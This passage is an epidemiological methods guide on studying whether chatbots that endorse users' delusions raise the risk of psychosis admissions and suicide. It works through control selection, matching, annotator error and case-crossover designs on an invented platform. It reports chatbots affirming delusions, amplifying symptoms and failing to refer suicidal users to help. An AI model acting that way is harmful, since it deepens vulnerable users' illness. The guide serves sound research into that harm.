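Each case also needs an index date, and several dates are possible. For example, a user of the invented platform might stop sleeping on 3 March, send her first delusional message on 24 March and enter hospital on 5 May. Her only week of heavy endorsement runs from 14 to 20 April.

| Index date | Four-week look-back window | Does she count as exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| First symptom, 3 March | 3 February to 2 March | No |
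| First delusional message, 24 March | 24 February to 23 March | No |
| Admission, 5 May | 7 April to 4 May | Yes |

Her controls' windows move with hers.

The admission date is precise and comes from outside the log, but it is late. The Danish man had already changed eight weeks before his admission, so a window covering the four weeks before admission would start after the change. If investigators dated the harm from the change instead, the window would run from about twelve to eight weeks before admission and cover most of the first month after he uploaded his diary.

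The Vanderbilt ratings suggest that he is not unusual. The raters sorted the 28 cases by the chatbot's role, using categories that the Harvard Gazette traces to Torous and two co-authors. The chatbot was an "amplifier" that worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases, a "catalyst" that set off new ones in three, the object of the delusion in six, and a "co-author" of the delusion in one. Only ten cases fell outside the amplifier group, so at least seven of the 17 first-episode patients must have had symptoms before the chatbot made them worse.

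Dating the harm from the first symptom deals with this problem, but that date is the hardest to establish. Patients and families reconstruct it afterwards and may be wrong by months. They may also choose the week heavy chatbot use began only because they remember it. Psychosis often starts gradually, with an early phase, called the prodrome, before anyone recognises the illness. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the psychiatrist Sarma calls the order of symptoms and chatbot use a "chicken and egg" problem.

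The first delusional message has an exact time, but it marks when the user told the chatbot about a belief, which may be long after the user came to hold it. Using it as the onset date also makes the conversation's text part of the definition again. The window before that message contains no delusional messages from the user, so the chatbot has had less to endorse. Heavy endorsement would then look rare among cases even if it later made many of them worse. If investigators use this date, the people who choose the message should see only the user's side of the log, so that the chatbot's replies can't influence their choice.

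The date of a suicide is usually clear, but how far back to look is not. In the news review, 20 of 61 articles placed the chatbot use within 48 hours of the outcome, five placed it days or weeks before, 11 placed it months before or longer, and 25 did not make the interval clear. The right index date depends on the question. Investigators studying what comes before suicidal thoughts should look back from the first sign of them, while those studying what distinguishes people who die from others with similar thoughts should look back from the death.

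Investigators should choose a date before they open the logs, then repeat the analysis with the alternative dates. If heavy endorsement is more common among cases in the weeks before admission, but not in the weeks before the first symptom, it might still have made the illness worse, but there would be little reason to think it started the illness.

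## Choosing unharmed users for comparison

Once investigators have a list of cases with index dates, they need controls to show how common the exposure is in the source population.

*Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. I. Principles* (Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1992) calls this the study base principle, under which cases and controls should represent the same population over the same period. This normally rules out anyone the study would not have counted as a case if they had been harmed. Controls don't have to resemble the general public or be mentally well. The invented study counts only hospital admissions, so a user with growing delusions who has never been admitted is a legitimate control.

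### Convenient groups that give wrong answers

Suppose the investigators choose 1,200 casual users, who open the chatbot once or twice a week, because their logs are short and quick to label. Perhaps only 24 of them, or 2%, had a heavy-endorsement week. The odds ratio becomes (90 × 1,176) / (210 × 24) = 21, compared with 3.86 when the controls represent the whole platform. The cases are the same in both calculations, and the higher ratio mostly reflects the difference between people who use the chatbot a lot and people who barely use it.

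Users of another product fail the test too, since an admission would not have made them cases on this platform. Wacholder and colleagues allow controls from outside the source population if the exposure is equally common there, so women could serve as controls for men in a study of blood groups. But chatbots may differ in how readily they endorse beliefs. Suppose endorsement had no link with harm, and 10% of both cases and other users on the platform were exposed. Controls from a rival product where only 5% of users were exposed would still produce an odds ratio of 2.1.

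Volunteers from a forum can hide a real link. People who join a forum about AI consciousness may receive as much endorsement as the cases do. If 30% of the volunteers were exposed, the odds ratio would be exactly 1. Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues (1992), in *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. II. Types of Controls*, describe a similar problem in a study of endometrial cancer, a cancer of the womb lining. Its controls were other women having a minor operation on the womb, and oestrogen use is related to the conditions that lead to that operation. These women were therefore a poor guide to how many women in general took oestrogen. (Forum members who agree to donate their logs may differ from other members as well.)

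Breslow, in *Case-Control Studies*, gives a formula for the size of such errors. If investigators include every case, the odds ratio they observe is the true one multiplied by

(sampling fraction of unexposed controls) / (sampling fraction of exposed controls)

If exposed users are twice as likely as unexposed users to end up as controls, the ratio falls by half, from 3.86 to 1.93. (Breslow's text says the estimate would double, but his own formula gives half.)

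Exclusions can do the same damage if investigators apply them to only one group. For instance, they might drop controls who have deleted their accounts but keep cases who did the same, because a hospital or family had saved the log. If people who receive a lot of endorsement rarely delete their accounts, the remaining controls will include too many of them. Wacholder and colleagues accept almost any exclusion that applies equally to cases and controls, since it only narrows the population under study.

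People who use the chatbot only for spreadsheets are also eligible as controls, even though they give it nothing implausible to endorse. Wacholder and colleagues argue that cases and controls do not need an equal opportunity for exposure. These users belong to the population that produced the cases, and without them the controls would no longer reflect how common exposure is in that population.

The source population is much harder to define when the cases come from a support group such as the Human Line Project, because it consists of users who would have joined the group if they had been harmed, and nobody can list them. Wacholder and colleagues describe the same problem with male infertility, which doctors diagnose only in men who seek help. Suitable controls would be men who would have sought help if they were infertile, but a random sample of men includes many who would not.

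### Drawing controls on each case's index date

A platform with account records can avoid most of these problems with a nested case-control study, which draws its cases and controls from one defined group followed over time. The invented user who entered hospital on 5 May would be one of the cases.

1. The investigators list everyone at risk on 5 May. This means everyone who had an account, had not yet had a first admission with psychosis, and would have entered the study as a case if admitted that day. Epidemiologists call this list the risk set.
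2. They set the case aside and draw four of the others at random, without looking at anyone's conversations.
3. They give all four the index date of 5 May, so that the look-back window runs from 7 April to 4 May for all five people.
4. They label the conversations in that window and record who had a heavy-endorsement week.
5. They repeat the procedure for the other 299 cases, making a new list each time.

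The same user can be drawn twice, and a control for a case in May can become a case in October. Such a user is still a valid control, because on 5 May they were at risk like everyone else. Investigators sometimes want to exclude future cases, but *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. III. Design Options* (Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues, 1992) advises against letting a person's later illness affect whether they are selected as a control. If endorsement does precede harm, excluding future cases would remove a disproportionate number of exposed users from the controls and inflate the odds ratio. The effect would be tiny with 300 cases in a million users, but larger with a broader definition of harm.

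Dormant accounts are a bigger problem for a chatbot study. Suppose half of the platform's users had not opened the chatbot in the four weeks before a typical index date, and investigators accept as cases only people who had used it during those weeks. If they draw controls from all million accounts, half the controls could not have been exposed. Restricting controls to active users would raise the proportion exposed from 10% to 20% and lower the odds ratio from 3.86 to 1.71. Any requirement of recent use must therefore apply to everyone in the risk set.

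Medical researchers already use this design on similar scales. *Suicide risk in primary care patients diagnosed with a personality disorder* compared 2,384 people who had died by suicide with 46,899 living controls from the same general practices, with up to twenty controls for each death. *Cardiac glycosides use and the risk of lung cancer* required each control to be alive, free of lung cancer and still registered with their practice when matched to a case, with at least a year of earlier follow-up. A chatbot study needs a similar minimum, because someone who joined the platform ten days ago can't have a full four-week window.

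### Why the odds ratio recovers the rate ratio

To measure the link directly, the investigators would label a year of conversations from all million users and count person-years, where one person followed for one year contributes one person-year. Users would move in and out of exposure as heavy-endorsement weeks came and went. If 10% were exposed at any given time, the million person-years would split into 100,000 exposed and 900,000 unexposed. The rates of admission would be

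exposed: 90 / 100,000 = 90 per 100,000 person-years

unexposed: 210 / 900,000 = 23.3 per 100,000 person-years

and the rate ratio would be 90 / 23.3 = 3.86.

The controls supply the missing denominators. Because the investigators draw them at random from the people at risk, on dates spread through the year, about one in ten will be exposed. The 120 exposed and 1,080 unexposed controls are in the same proportion as the 100,000 and 900,000 person-years, so

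(90 / 210) / (120 / 1,080) = (90 / 210) / (100,000 / 900,000) = (90 / 100,000) / (210 / 900,000)

The left side is the odds ratio and the right side is the rate ratio. The harm doesn't have to be rare for this to work, because the controls represent time at risk rather than people who remained unharmed all year. The investigators reach the same 3.86, with more uncertainty, after reading four weeks of conversation from 1,500 people.

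The simple table can mislead if exposure becomes more or less common during the year. Suppose a new model version endorses beliefs more often in the autumn, when admissions rise for other reasons. Exposure and admissions would then rise together even if they had no link. Breslow solves this by comparing each case only with people at risk at the same time, which requires an analysis that keeps each case with its own controls.

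### Case-cohort studies

In a case-cohort study, investigators draw one random sample, called a subcohort, from the whole population at the start, regardless of who is later harmed. They compare each case with the subcohort members who are still at risk on the case's index date. They can use the same subcohort to study psychosis, mania and suicide attempts, and because it is a random sample, they can also use it to estimate how common an exposure is on the platform.

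The drawback of using a subcohort with chat logs is the amount of labelling. Breslow and Day point out that investigators in a nested study need to determine a control's exposure only for the time when they selected that control. On the invented platform, that means labelling four weeks of conversation for each of 1,200 controls. A subcohort of 1,200 would serve as the comparison for cases throughout the year, so investigators would have to label all 52 weeks for each member, about 13 times as much. There would be no such difference for a fixed trait, such as birth year.

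A company might still accept the extra work. According to *Design and analysis issues in gene and environment studies*, people running a prevention trial often want to monitor a subset of participants during the trial, which a case-control study doesn't allow because it collects histories only after cases occur. A company that labelled a subcohort's messages each week could notice within days that a new model had doubled the rate of heavy endorsement, long before enough users had been hospitalised to make a study of harm possible.

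### How many controls per case

The usual choice of four controls per case comes from a formula for statistical efficiency, the precision of a study compared with one that has the same cases and unlimited controls. Uncertainty in the odds ratio comes partly from the cases and partly from the controls. If exposure is equally common in both groups, m controls per case contribute 1/m as much variance (the square of the standard error) as the cases do. The efficiency is therefore

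1 / (1 + 1/m) = m / (m + 1)

One control gives 50%, four give 80%, and each further control adds little. But the formula assumes an odds ratio close to 1, and Breslow notes that more controls can be worthwhile when investigators want to estimate a large ratio accurately, as in the invented study.

| Controls per case | Efficiency by m/(m + 1) | Efficiency in the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
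| 2 | 67% | 46% |
| 4 | 80% | 63% |
| 10 | 91% | 81% |
| 20 | 95% | 90% |

With one control per case, about 30 controls would be exposed, and chance variation in that number would cause most of the uncertainty in the result. Going from four controls per case to twenty would narrow the 95% interval from 2.83–5.26 to 2.97–5.01, but the investigators would have to open the conversations of 6,300 people instead of 1,500. Wacholder and colleagues recommend finding more cases instead, by studying a larger population or a longer period. If the platform followed its users for two years and found 600 cases, four controls for each would give an interval of about 3.10–4.80 from 3,000 people.

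### Matching

Investigators can draw controls only from members of the risk set who resemble the case. The lung cancer study matched on year of birth, sex, date of joining the cohort and length of follow-up. On a chatbot platform, age and sex are natural choices because both relate to the risk of psychosis and perhaps to how people use the chatbot. Length of membership matters if new users behave differently from people who have had years to form habits. Drawing from the risk set already matches on calendar time, but model version could still matter if users can choose between versions, since people who stay with an older, more agreeable model may also be lonelier.

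Matching alone does not remove confounding, which is distortion by another factor linked to both exposure and harm. It can also create a distortion that the analysis must undo. Breslow gives a fictitious example in which exposure multiplies the rate of disease by five in both men and women. Sex has no effect on the disease, but 90% of men and only 10% of women are exposed. Most cases are therefore men, and matching on sex makes most controls men too. As a result, 71% of controls are exposed, compared with 50% of the population. Pooling everyone in one table gives an odds ratio of 2, while analysing men and women separately gives the correct value of 5 for each.

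Matching often improves efficiency only modestly. In Breslow's calculations, not matching on a strong confounder reduced efficiency by at most 26%, as long as the investigators adjusted for it in the analysis. He suggests that matching on sex and broad age groups is usually enough. Matching on many factors can also leave some cases with no suitable control, although that is less likely with a million users to choose from.

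### Conditional logistic regression

The standard analysis for matched sets is conditional logistic regression. Prentice and Breslow (1978), in *Retrospective Studies and Failure Time Models*, adapted it from the Cox model, which multiplies a baseline rate of harm by a factor that depends on exposure. If x is 1 for an exposed user and 0 for an unexposed one, a user's rate on a given date is

baseline rate × exp(βx)

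so an exposed user's rate is exp(β) times an unexposed user's. Each matched set contains one case, numbered 0, and four controls, numbered 1 to 4. Given that exactly one of the five entered hospital on the index date, the probability that it was the person who actually did is

exp(βx₀) / [exp(βx₀) + exp(βx₁) + exp(βx₂) + exp(βx₃) + exp(βx₄)]

The baseline rate appears in every term, so it cancels. Investigators therefore don't need to know how the risk of psychosis varies with age or season, as long as the five people in each set share the same baseline. They multiply these probabilities across all 300 sets to get the likelihood, then find the value of β that makes it largest. The estimated rate ratio is exp(β).

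For example, suppose the case and one of the four controls were exposed. If the rate ratio is 3.86, the probability that the case is the one harmed is 3.86 / (3.86 + 3.86 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.36. If endorsement has no link with harm, the probability is 1/5. This set is therefore evidence for a ratio above 1. If nobody in a set was exposed, the probability is 1/5 whatever the ratio is, so the set contributes nothing to the estimate.

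Matching also prevents the study from estimating the effects of the matching factors. If the five people in each set all used the same model version, the study can't show whether one version is more dangerous than another, though it can still show whether endorsement is more strongly linked to harm on one version by comparing sets from different versions.

Ordinary logistic regression with a separate baseline for each matched set can give a badly wrong odds ratio. *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets*, a chapter by Breslow and Day, shows that, with one control per case, this method estimates the square of the true odds ratio. The chapter analyses 63 pairs from a Los Angeles study of endometrial cancer. In 29 pairs only the case had taken oestrogen, and in three only the control had. The conditional estimate is 29/3, or 9.7, while the ordinary method would give 93.

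### Matching on hours of use

Matching users on hours of use or conversation length could remove the effect the study is looking for, though it may seem fair because harmed users often have very long conversations. Suppose endorsement harms people by keeping them talking late into the night, so that they stop sleeping and see less of their friends. Long hours are then part of how endorsement causes harm.

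The table divides the invented platform into heavy and light users, assuming for illustration that endorsement does harm only by increasing hours of use.

| Hours of use | Heavy-endorsement week | Person-years | Admissions | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Yes | 80,000 | 88 | 110 |
| Heavy | No | 120,000 | 132 | 110 |
| Light | Yes | 20,000 | 2 | 10 |
| Light | No | 780,000 | 78 | 10 |

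There are still 90 exposed and 210 unexposed admissions, and the overall rate ratio is still 3.86. But if investigators match cases and controls on heavy versus light use, they get an odds ratio of 1. They might then report that endorsement is harmless, even though reducing it would have prevented most of the exposed users' admissions.

Epidemiologists call this overmatching. Wacholder and colleagues give the example of endometrial hyperplasia, a thickening of the womb lining that oestrogen can cause and that can lead to cancer. If researchers match on hyperplasia, they cannot measure the full effect of oestrogen on cancer. Matching on early signs of a user's illness, such as messages sent at four in the morning, raises the same problem.

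However, the table would look the same if some people were already heavy users, received more endorsement because they exchanged more messages, and fell ill for reasons connected with that use. Hours of use would then be a confounder, and the right answer would be 1. The definition of exposure makes this a real possibility, because someone who receives 500 messages a week has many more chances to reach five endorsements than someone who receives ten messages.

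The order of events can help separate the two explanations. Investigators could adjust for hours of use in a period before the heavy endorsement began, since the endorsement can't have changed those hours. Wacholder and colleagues warn that analysis cannot correct overmatching in the design, so investigators should not match on recent hours. They should still record recent hours and run the analysis both with and without adjusting for them.

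A milder form of overmatching reduces precision without biasing the result. Suppose the platform has a setting that makes the chatbot more agreeable, and the setting affects harm only through endorsement. If investigators match on this setting, cases and controls will tend to have the same exposure, and many matched sets will contribute little or nothing to the estimate.

### A strong link can still make a poor alarm

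A company that read about a rate ratio of 3.86 might want to flag every user who had a heavy-endorsement week in the previous four weeks. That would be 100,000 people at any given time. They have 90 admissions per 100,000 person-years, and four weeks is 28/365 of a year, so the number of flagged users who would enter hospital in the next four weeks is about

100,000 × (28 / 365) × (90 / 100,000) = 6.9

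That is about seven people, or one in every 14,500 flagged users. Another 16 admissions would occur among the 900,000 unflagged users. The earlier figure of roughly one admission per 1,100 flagged users was more favourable only because it treated exposure as fixed and counted admissions over a whole year.

Even a far stronger link would not make this alarm useful, because the whole platform has only about 23 admissions in four weeks. If all of them occurred among the 100,000 flagged users, the odds ratio would be infinite, but the company would still flag more than 4,300 people for each admission. To make one flag in a hundred correct while still catching seven admissions, the company would need a pattern that picked out only about 700 users.

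Smoking is also strongly linked to lung cancer but doesn't usefully predict who will die of it in a given year. Doll and Hill estimated death rates for London men aged 45 to 64 by combining their case-control data with official counts of people and deaths. In Breslow's reconstruction of these estimates, lung cancer each year killed 4.76 in every 1,000 men who smoked 50 or more cigarettes a day and 0.14 in every 1,000 non-smokers. The rate was 34 times as high for the heaviest smokers (although the non-smokers' figure rests on only two cases), yet more than 99% of them did not die of lung cancer in a given year.

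The case-control sample can make an alarm look much better than it is, because one in five people in the sample is a case, compared with about one in 3,300 on the platform over the year. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* addresses this problem in nested case-control studies. Investigators can correct for it by weighting each control to represent the many users they did not sample.

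An alarm's value also depends on the response it triggers. A company could not have clinicians telephone 100,000 people every four weeks. It could make the chatbot less willing to endorse implausible beliefs when talking with any of them, at little cost per user, but that would prevent admissions only if endorsement causes harm.

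## Turning conversations into measurable patterns

With cases, controls and index dates settled, the investigators on the invented platform have four weeks of conversation from each of 1,500 people. Some logs contain a dozen messages and others thousands. For the analysis, each person must be classified as either exposed or unexposed, and each step in classifying them can introduce errors.

### Labelling each message

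The first step is a codebook that defines each pattern precisely enough for two readers to apply it the same way. In the study of 19 harmed users, a chatbot endorses a delusion if it expresses real belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. Fiction, jokes, hypotheticals and common beliefs such as astrology don't count. Moore and colleagues started with 53 codes. They compared their own labels with a model's in three rounds, rewrote definitions that caused disagreement, and ended with 28 codes.

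Even careful definitions can overlap. The codebook uses a chatbot's statement that the user had "birthed the age of conscious emergence" as an example of both grand significance and delusional thinking.

The LLM annotator, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, read each message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well it fitted a code. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match, but the cutoff was 9 for the codes about suicide and violence and for a few others. A higher cutoff gives fewer false alarms but misses more real examples.

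Investigators must also decide which messages count as part of a conversation. ChatGPT exports each conversation as a branching tree, because a user who edits a message or requests a new reply starts a new branch. Moore and colleagues kept one branch per conversation, usually the one the user was on last. If someone regenerates a reply until the chatbot agrees with them, this method drops the earlier replies, even though the user saw them.

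### From labels to one exposure per user

The table shows four weeks of labels for three invented users, with several ways to summarise them.

| Summary over the look-back window | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot messages | 400 | 400 | 40 |
| Endorsing messages in weeks 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 13 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Any occurrence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of messages | 5% | 5% | 10% |
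| Rate per day | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Trend (week 4 minus week 1) | 0 | +12 | 0 |
| Longest run of endorsing messages | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Heavy-endorsement week | Yes | Yes | No |

Users A and B have identical totals and differ only in the trend and the longest run. User C has the highest share of endorsing messages but no heavy-endorsement week, because she uses the chatbot so little. "Any occurrence" makes sense for rare and serious events, such as a reply that encourages self-harm. It is nearly useless for common patterns, since anyone who talks to a chatbot long enough will probably receive at least one endorsement.

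None of these summaries measures how much a belief affects someone's life. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026) describes a system that takes recordings by people with delusions and labels the theme of each delusion, how the person feels about it, and what they do in response. A chatbot study could likewise separate a strange idea that a user mentions once from one that leads them to quit their job.

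The length of the look-back window matters as much as the summary. Suppose only recent endorsement is linked to harm, but the investigators extend the window from four weeks to six months. If a fifth of the previously unexposed people in each group had a heavy-endorsement week in the added months, the number exposed rises to 132 cases and 336 controls, and the odds ratio falls from 3.86 to 2.02. But if harm builds up over half a year, a four-week window is too short because it misses most of the relevant conversation. Investigators should therefore choose the length according to how quickly they think the pattern could lead to harm.

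### Measuring how a conversation develops

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin and colleagues argue for measures such as trends and runs. They criticise safety tests, most of which grade a chatbot's final reply after one or a few turns. In their view, risk often builds over days or weeks as a user becomes more certain, sleeps less and withdraws from other people, and this can happen without any single reply looking unsafe. They compare grading only the output to aiming alcohol programmes only at people who already have jaundice.

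They propose treating the whole dialogue as the unit of evaluation and scoring it turn by turn. Researchers could then report when the first warning sign appears, whether the chatbot challenges a contradiction, and whether its safety responses continue. For long logs, they suggest sliding windows, which apply the same measurement to overlapping stretches of conversation. The heavy-endorsement week can begin on any day, so a program has to look for it in the same way, by checking 22 overlapping weeks in each 28-day window.

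Some evidence suggests that the earlier conversation affects how a chatbot responds. When Moore and colleagues gave the newer models in *DelusionEval* an extra 350 earlier messages, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm after a suicidal message rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A test that used only the last few messages would have missed this increase.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) used simulated conversations with six chatbots to count how many turns in a row the chatbot had accepted the user's premises by the time the user talked about self-harm or harming others. After runs of four or more such turns, chatbots directed users to help in about 24% of turns in delusional conversations, compared with 60% in matched conversations about distress alone. However, the calculation pools all six chatbots, and some may both accept premises readily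 and seldom refer anyone to help. Simulated users also can't come to harm, so run length is still only a candidate precursor.

Trends and runs need more data than totals do. A user with six messages in four weeks has no meaningful trend, and one wrong label can split a run of nine into two runs of four.

### How accurate the annotator is

To test their annotator, Moore and colleagues labelled 560 messages by hand, 20 for each code. The annotator had flagged half of them, and the researchers picked the rest at random. Three people judged each message without seeing the annotator's label. Their agreement with one another was .613 on kappa, a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotator's agreement with the human majority was .566.

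The annotator matched the majority on 77.9% of messages, which sounds better than .566. But two labellers who guessed at random, while saying "yes" as often as the annotator and the humans did, would have matched on about 48.9%. Kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the annotator closed:

(0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) = 0.57

Agreement varied between codes. It was about .90 for isolation and for a chatbot's romantic interest, .49 for endorsing a delusion and .24 for grand significance. The researchers warn that agreement was only .08 for messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its abilities. However, their detailed results list .25 for that code and .03 for a chatbot's expressions of friendship. All these figures are rough because there were only 20 messages per code.

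The 280 random messages are a better guide to everyday use, because half of the full sample consisted of messages the annotator had already flagged. Among the random messages, the annotator found 19 of the 25 real matches but also flagged 30 of the other 255 (11.8%), so most of its flags were wrong. Moore and colleagues recommend it only for broad statistics or for filtering messages before people read them.

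A false-alarm rate of 11.8% could ruin an exposure based on a count. Suppose a user receives 20 chatbot messages in a week and none endorses anything. If errors are independent, the chance of five or more false flags is about 8%. For a user who receives 100 such messages, it is over 99%. Nearly all heavy users would count as exposed. If harmed users talk to chatbots more, the annotator's errors would create a link between exposure and harm, even though its error rate was the same for everyone. The investigators would need a much more accurate annotator for this code, or people to check the flagged messages.

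All 560 messages came from harmed users, so the test can't show how well the annotator works on other people's conversations. The accuracy also may not hold when a different model does the annotation. *DelusionEval* used GPT-5.1 with the same codes and cutoffs, but quotes the accuracy figures from the earlier study, which used Gemini 3 Flash.

### How labelling errors change the odds ratio

Suppose that, after all these steps, the invented study correctly identifies 80% of the truly exposed users (its sensitivity) and 95% of the truly unexposed ones (its specificity). These rates apply to whole users rather than messages, and they are the same for cases and controls. On average, the numbers labelled exposed would be

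cases: 0.80 × 90 + 0.05 × 210 = 82.5

controls: 0.80 × 120 + 0.05 × 1,080 = 150

The odds ratio is then (82.5 × 1,050) / (217.5 × 150) = 2.66, although the true value is 3.86. Epidemiologists call this non-differential misclassification because the error rates are the same in both groups. The European food safety agency's *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence* says it usually makes an association look weaker. But *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, a critical review, notes that such misclassification can exaggerate risk when exposure has several levels, such as none, some and heavy.

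Labelling errors that are more common in one group than the other can create a link where none exists. The annotator sees the user's messages along with the chatbot's reply. If a user writes that the neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts and the chatbot answers "That sounds exhausting", the annotator might label the reply an endorsement because of what the user wrote. Cases probably write more messages like this than controls do.

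Suppose endorsement has no link with harm, so that 10% of each group is truly exposed, but specificity drops to 85% for cases:

cases: 0.80 × 30 + 0.15 × 270 = 64.5

controls: 0.80 × 120 + 0.05 × 1,080 = 150

The odds ratio is (64.5 × 1,050) / (235.5 × 150) = 1.92, and the annotator's errors create the entire association. With the same errors, a true ratio of 3.86 would appear as 3.69, because the two kinds of distortion nearly cancel out. A believable result is therefore not evidence that the labels are accurate.

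High overall accuracy doesn't prevent this. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a drug study in which annotators labelled the outcome and the true effect was 1.0. An annotator with 85% accuracy and random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two others were about 94% accurate but missed more side effects in one treatment group than in the other, and their estimates were 0.37 and 1.43. Models can also make opposite mistakes on the same task. When Aquilina and colleagues had chatbots judge whether a user was delusional, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of turns that contained only distress, while OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional ones. Both are small models, and stronger ones may do better, but investigators would have to check.

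### Preventing and correcting the errors

Hiding the user's messages from the annotator removes the most obvious source of bias. This works for codes such as romantic interest, which a reader can usually judge from the chatbot's message alone. It doesn't work for codes such as endorsing a delusion, because a reply like "Yes, exactly" endorses a delusion only if the user has just stated one. For such codes, investigators could replace the user's message with a short, neutral summary of the claim. They could also take replies whose correct label doesn't depend on the user's message, show each one to the annotator after a delusional message and after an ordinary one, and count how often the label changes.

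The annotator shouldn't know who is a case, since that could bias the annotations. Investigators can shuffle messages from both groups, remove references to hospital, and use the same model and instructions throughout. *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings*, a European review of pesticide studies, describes a similar bias among human interviewers, who may question people differently if they know who is a case.

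People should then label a random sample of users from each group by hand, so that investigators can estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for cases and controls. With those figures, they can correct the count in each group:

truly exposed = (labelled exposed − (1 − specificity) × group size) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the cases in the last example, this gives (64.5 − 45) / 0.65 = 30, the true number of exposed cases. If the investigators had validated the annotator only in controls and used the 95% specificity for everyone, they would have got 66 exposed cases and an odds ratio of 2.54, so the correction would have made the false association stronger.

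A small validation sample isn't enough. If people check 100 unexposed users and find that the annotator was right about 95, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. In the example where a ratio of 3.86 appeared as 2.66, the corrected ratio would be about 14 at the bottom of that range and 3.1 at the top, even with sensitivity fixed at 80%. A published interval should include this uncertainty. The human labels also have to be better than the model's, which they won't be if the same delusional messages mislead both people and the model.

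Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi (2013), in *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, found in simulations that another correction, the inverse matrix method, was more efficient. It uses predictive values, such as the share of people labelled exposed who really are exposed. In the first example, this share is 87% for cases and 64% for controls, even though the annotator is equally accurate in both groups, so investigators can't use one group's value for the other.

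Software can make such corrections within a regression, but some packages handle only errors in the outcome. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists one package, pspa, that also handles errors in a predictor. A chatbot study needs this because the language model labels the exposure, which is the predictor. If no validation sample exists, investigators can at least repeat the analysis over a range of plausible error rates. *Cat exposure and asthma outcomes in a cohort of children* did this and found plausible corrected odds ratios both above and below 1.

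### Testing many patterns at once

Automated labelling makes it easy to test many patterns, but each further test reduces privacy and adds another chance of a false finding. If investigators test 100 patterns that have no link with harm at the 5% level, about five will look significant by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 99.4%. Testing 28 codes with five summaries and three window lengths makes 420 combinations, which would produce about 21 false findings if none were linked with harm.

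Choosing among annotators adds more hidden tests. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses. By choosing among models and rewording the instructions, the researchers could produce a statistically significant result for 94.4% of hypotheses with no true effect.

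Investigators should therefore name a few main hypotheses before they see any results, and fix the model, instructions, cutoff, summary and window for each. On the invented platform, the main hypothesis would be that cases are more likely than controls to have had a heavy-endorsement week in the four weeks before the index date. Investigators can also explore other patterns, as long as they report how many they tried.

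In exploratory work, investigators can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false findings among the patterns they report. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no link. With 100 tests and a 5% limit, investigators rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare them in turn with thresholds of 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015 and so on. They accept every result up to the last one that falls within its threshold. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0008, 0.0012 and 0.006, and all the later ones exceed their thresholds. The first three patterns pass, but the fourth fails, although 0.006 would have looked convincing as a single test. Under the stricter Bonferroni rule, which requires every p-value to be below 0.0005, only the first would pass.

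Patterns that pass need confirmation in new data, such as the next year's cases and controls. If five false findings went on to a second study, the chance that at least one would be significant again at the 5% level is about 23%. The second study would also give a less biased estimate of each real link, since the links that stand out among 100 tend to look stronger than they are, partly by chance.

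New data can't correct an annotator's bias, however. If specificity is again 85% for cases and 95% for controls, a pattern with no link to harm will show the same odds ratio of about 1.92, and the second study will seem to confirm the first. The investigators need to validate the labels in both groups again.

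## Comparing a user's own earlier and later sessions

Harmed users will differ from even carefully chosen controls in ways that chat logs don't record. A case-crossover study uses each harmed person as their own control, which removes the differences that stay fixed over time. Some labelling errors may also cancel out, since an annotator that misreads a user's sarcasm will probably misread it in both the earlier and later sessions.

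### The case-crossover design

Malcolm Maclure introduced the design in 1991. Investigators pick a stretch of time just before the harm, called the hazard window, and one or more earlier stretches of the same length, called control windows. They then check whether the exposure was more common in the hazard window.

On the invented platform, the hazard window could be the seven days before admission, and the control window could be the fourth week before admission (days 22 to 28). The investigators have already labelled both weeks for all 300 cases.

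| Invented cases | Heavy endorsement in fourth week back | None in fourth week back |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy endorsement in last week | 20 | 36 |
| None in last week | 15 | 229 |

The 229 include 19 of the 90 exposed cases, whose heavy-endorsement weeks didn't coincide with either window.

Suppose a user's risk of admission is r after an ordinary week and r × OR after a week of heavy endorsement. If only one of the user's two weeks was exposed, the probability that the admission followed that week rather than the other is

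(r × OR) / (r × OR + r) = OR / (OR + 1)

The user's baseline risk, r, cancels, along with every fixed factor that contributes to it. For users exposed in both weeks or in neither, the probability is 1/2 whatever the odds ratio, so those 249 cases don't help estimate it. Among the other 51, the exposed week was the last one in 36 cases and the fourth week back in 15, which gives an odds ratio of 36/15 = 2.4. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/36 + 1/15) = 0.307, so the 95% interval is 1.31 to 4.38.

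This is lower than the 3.86 from the comparison with other users. Part of the 3.86 may reflect lasting differences between people, such as a lifelong taste for mysticism that leads to both endorsement and illness. But the two figures also use different time windows and answer slightly different questions. *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review of self-controlled designs in drug research, describes the traditional distinction as "why me" for comparisons between people and "why now" for comparisons within one person.

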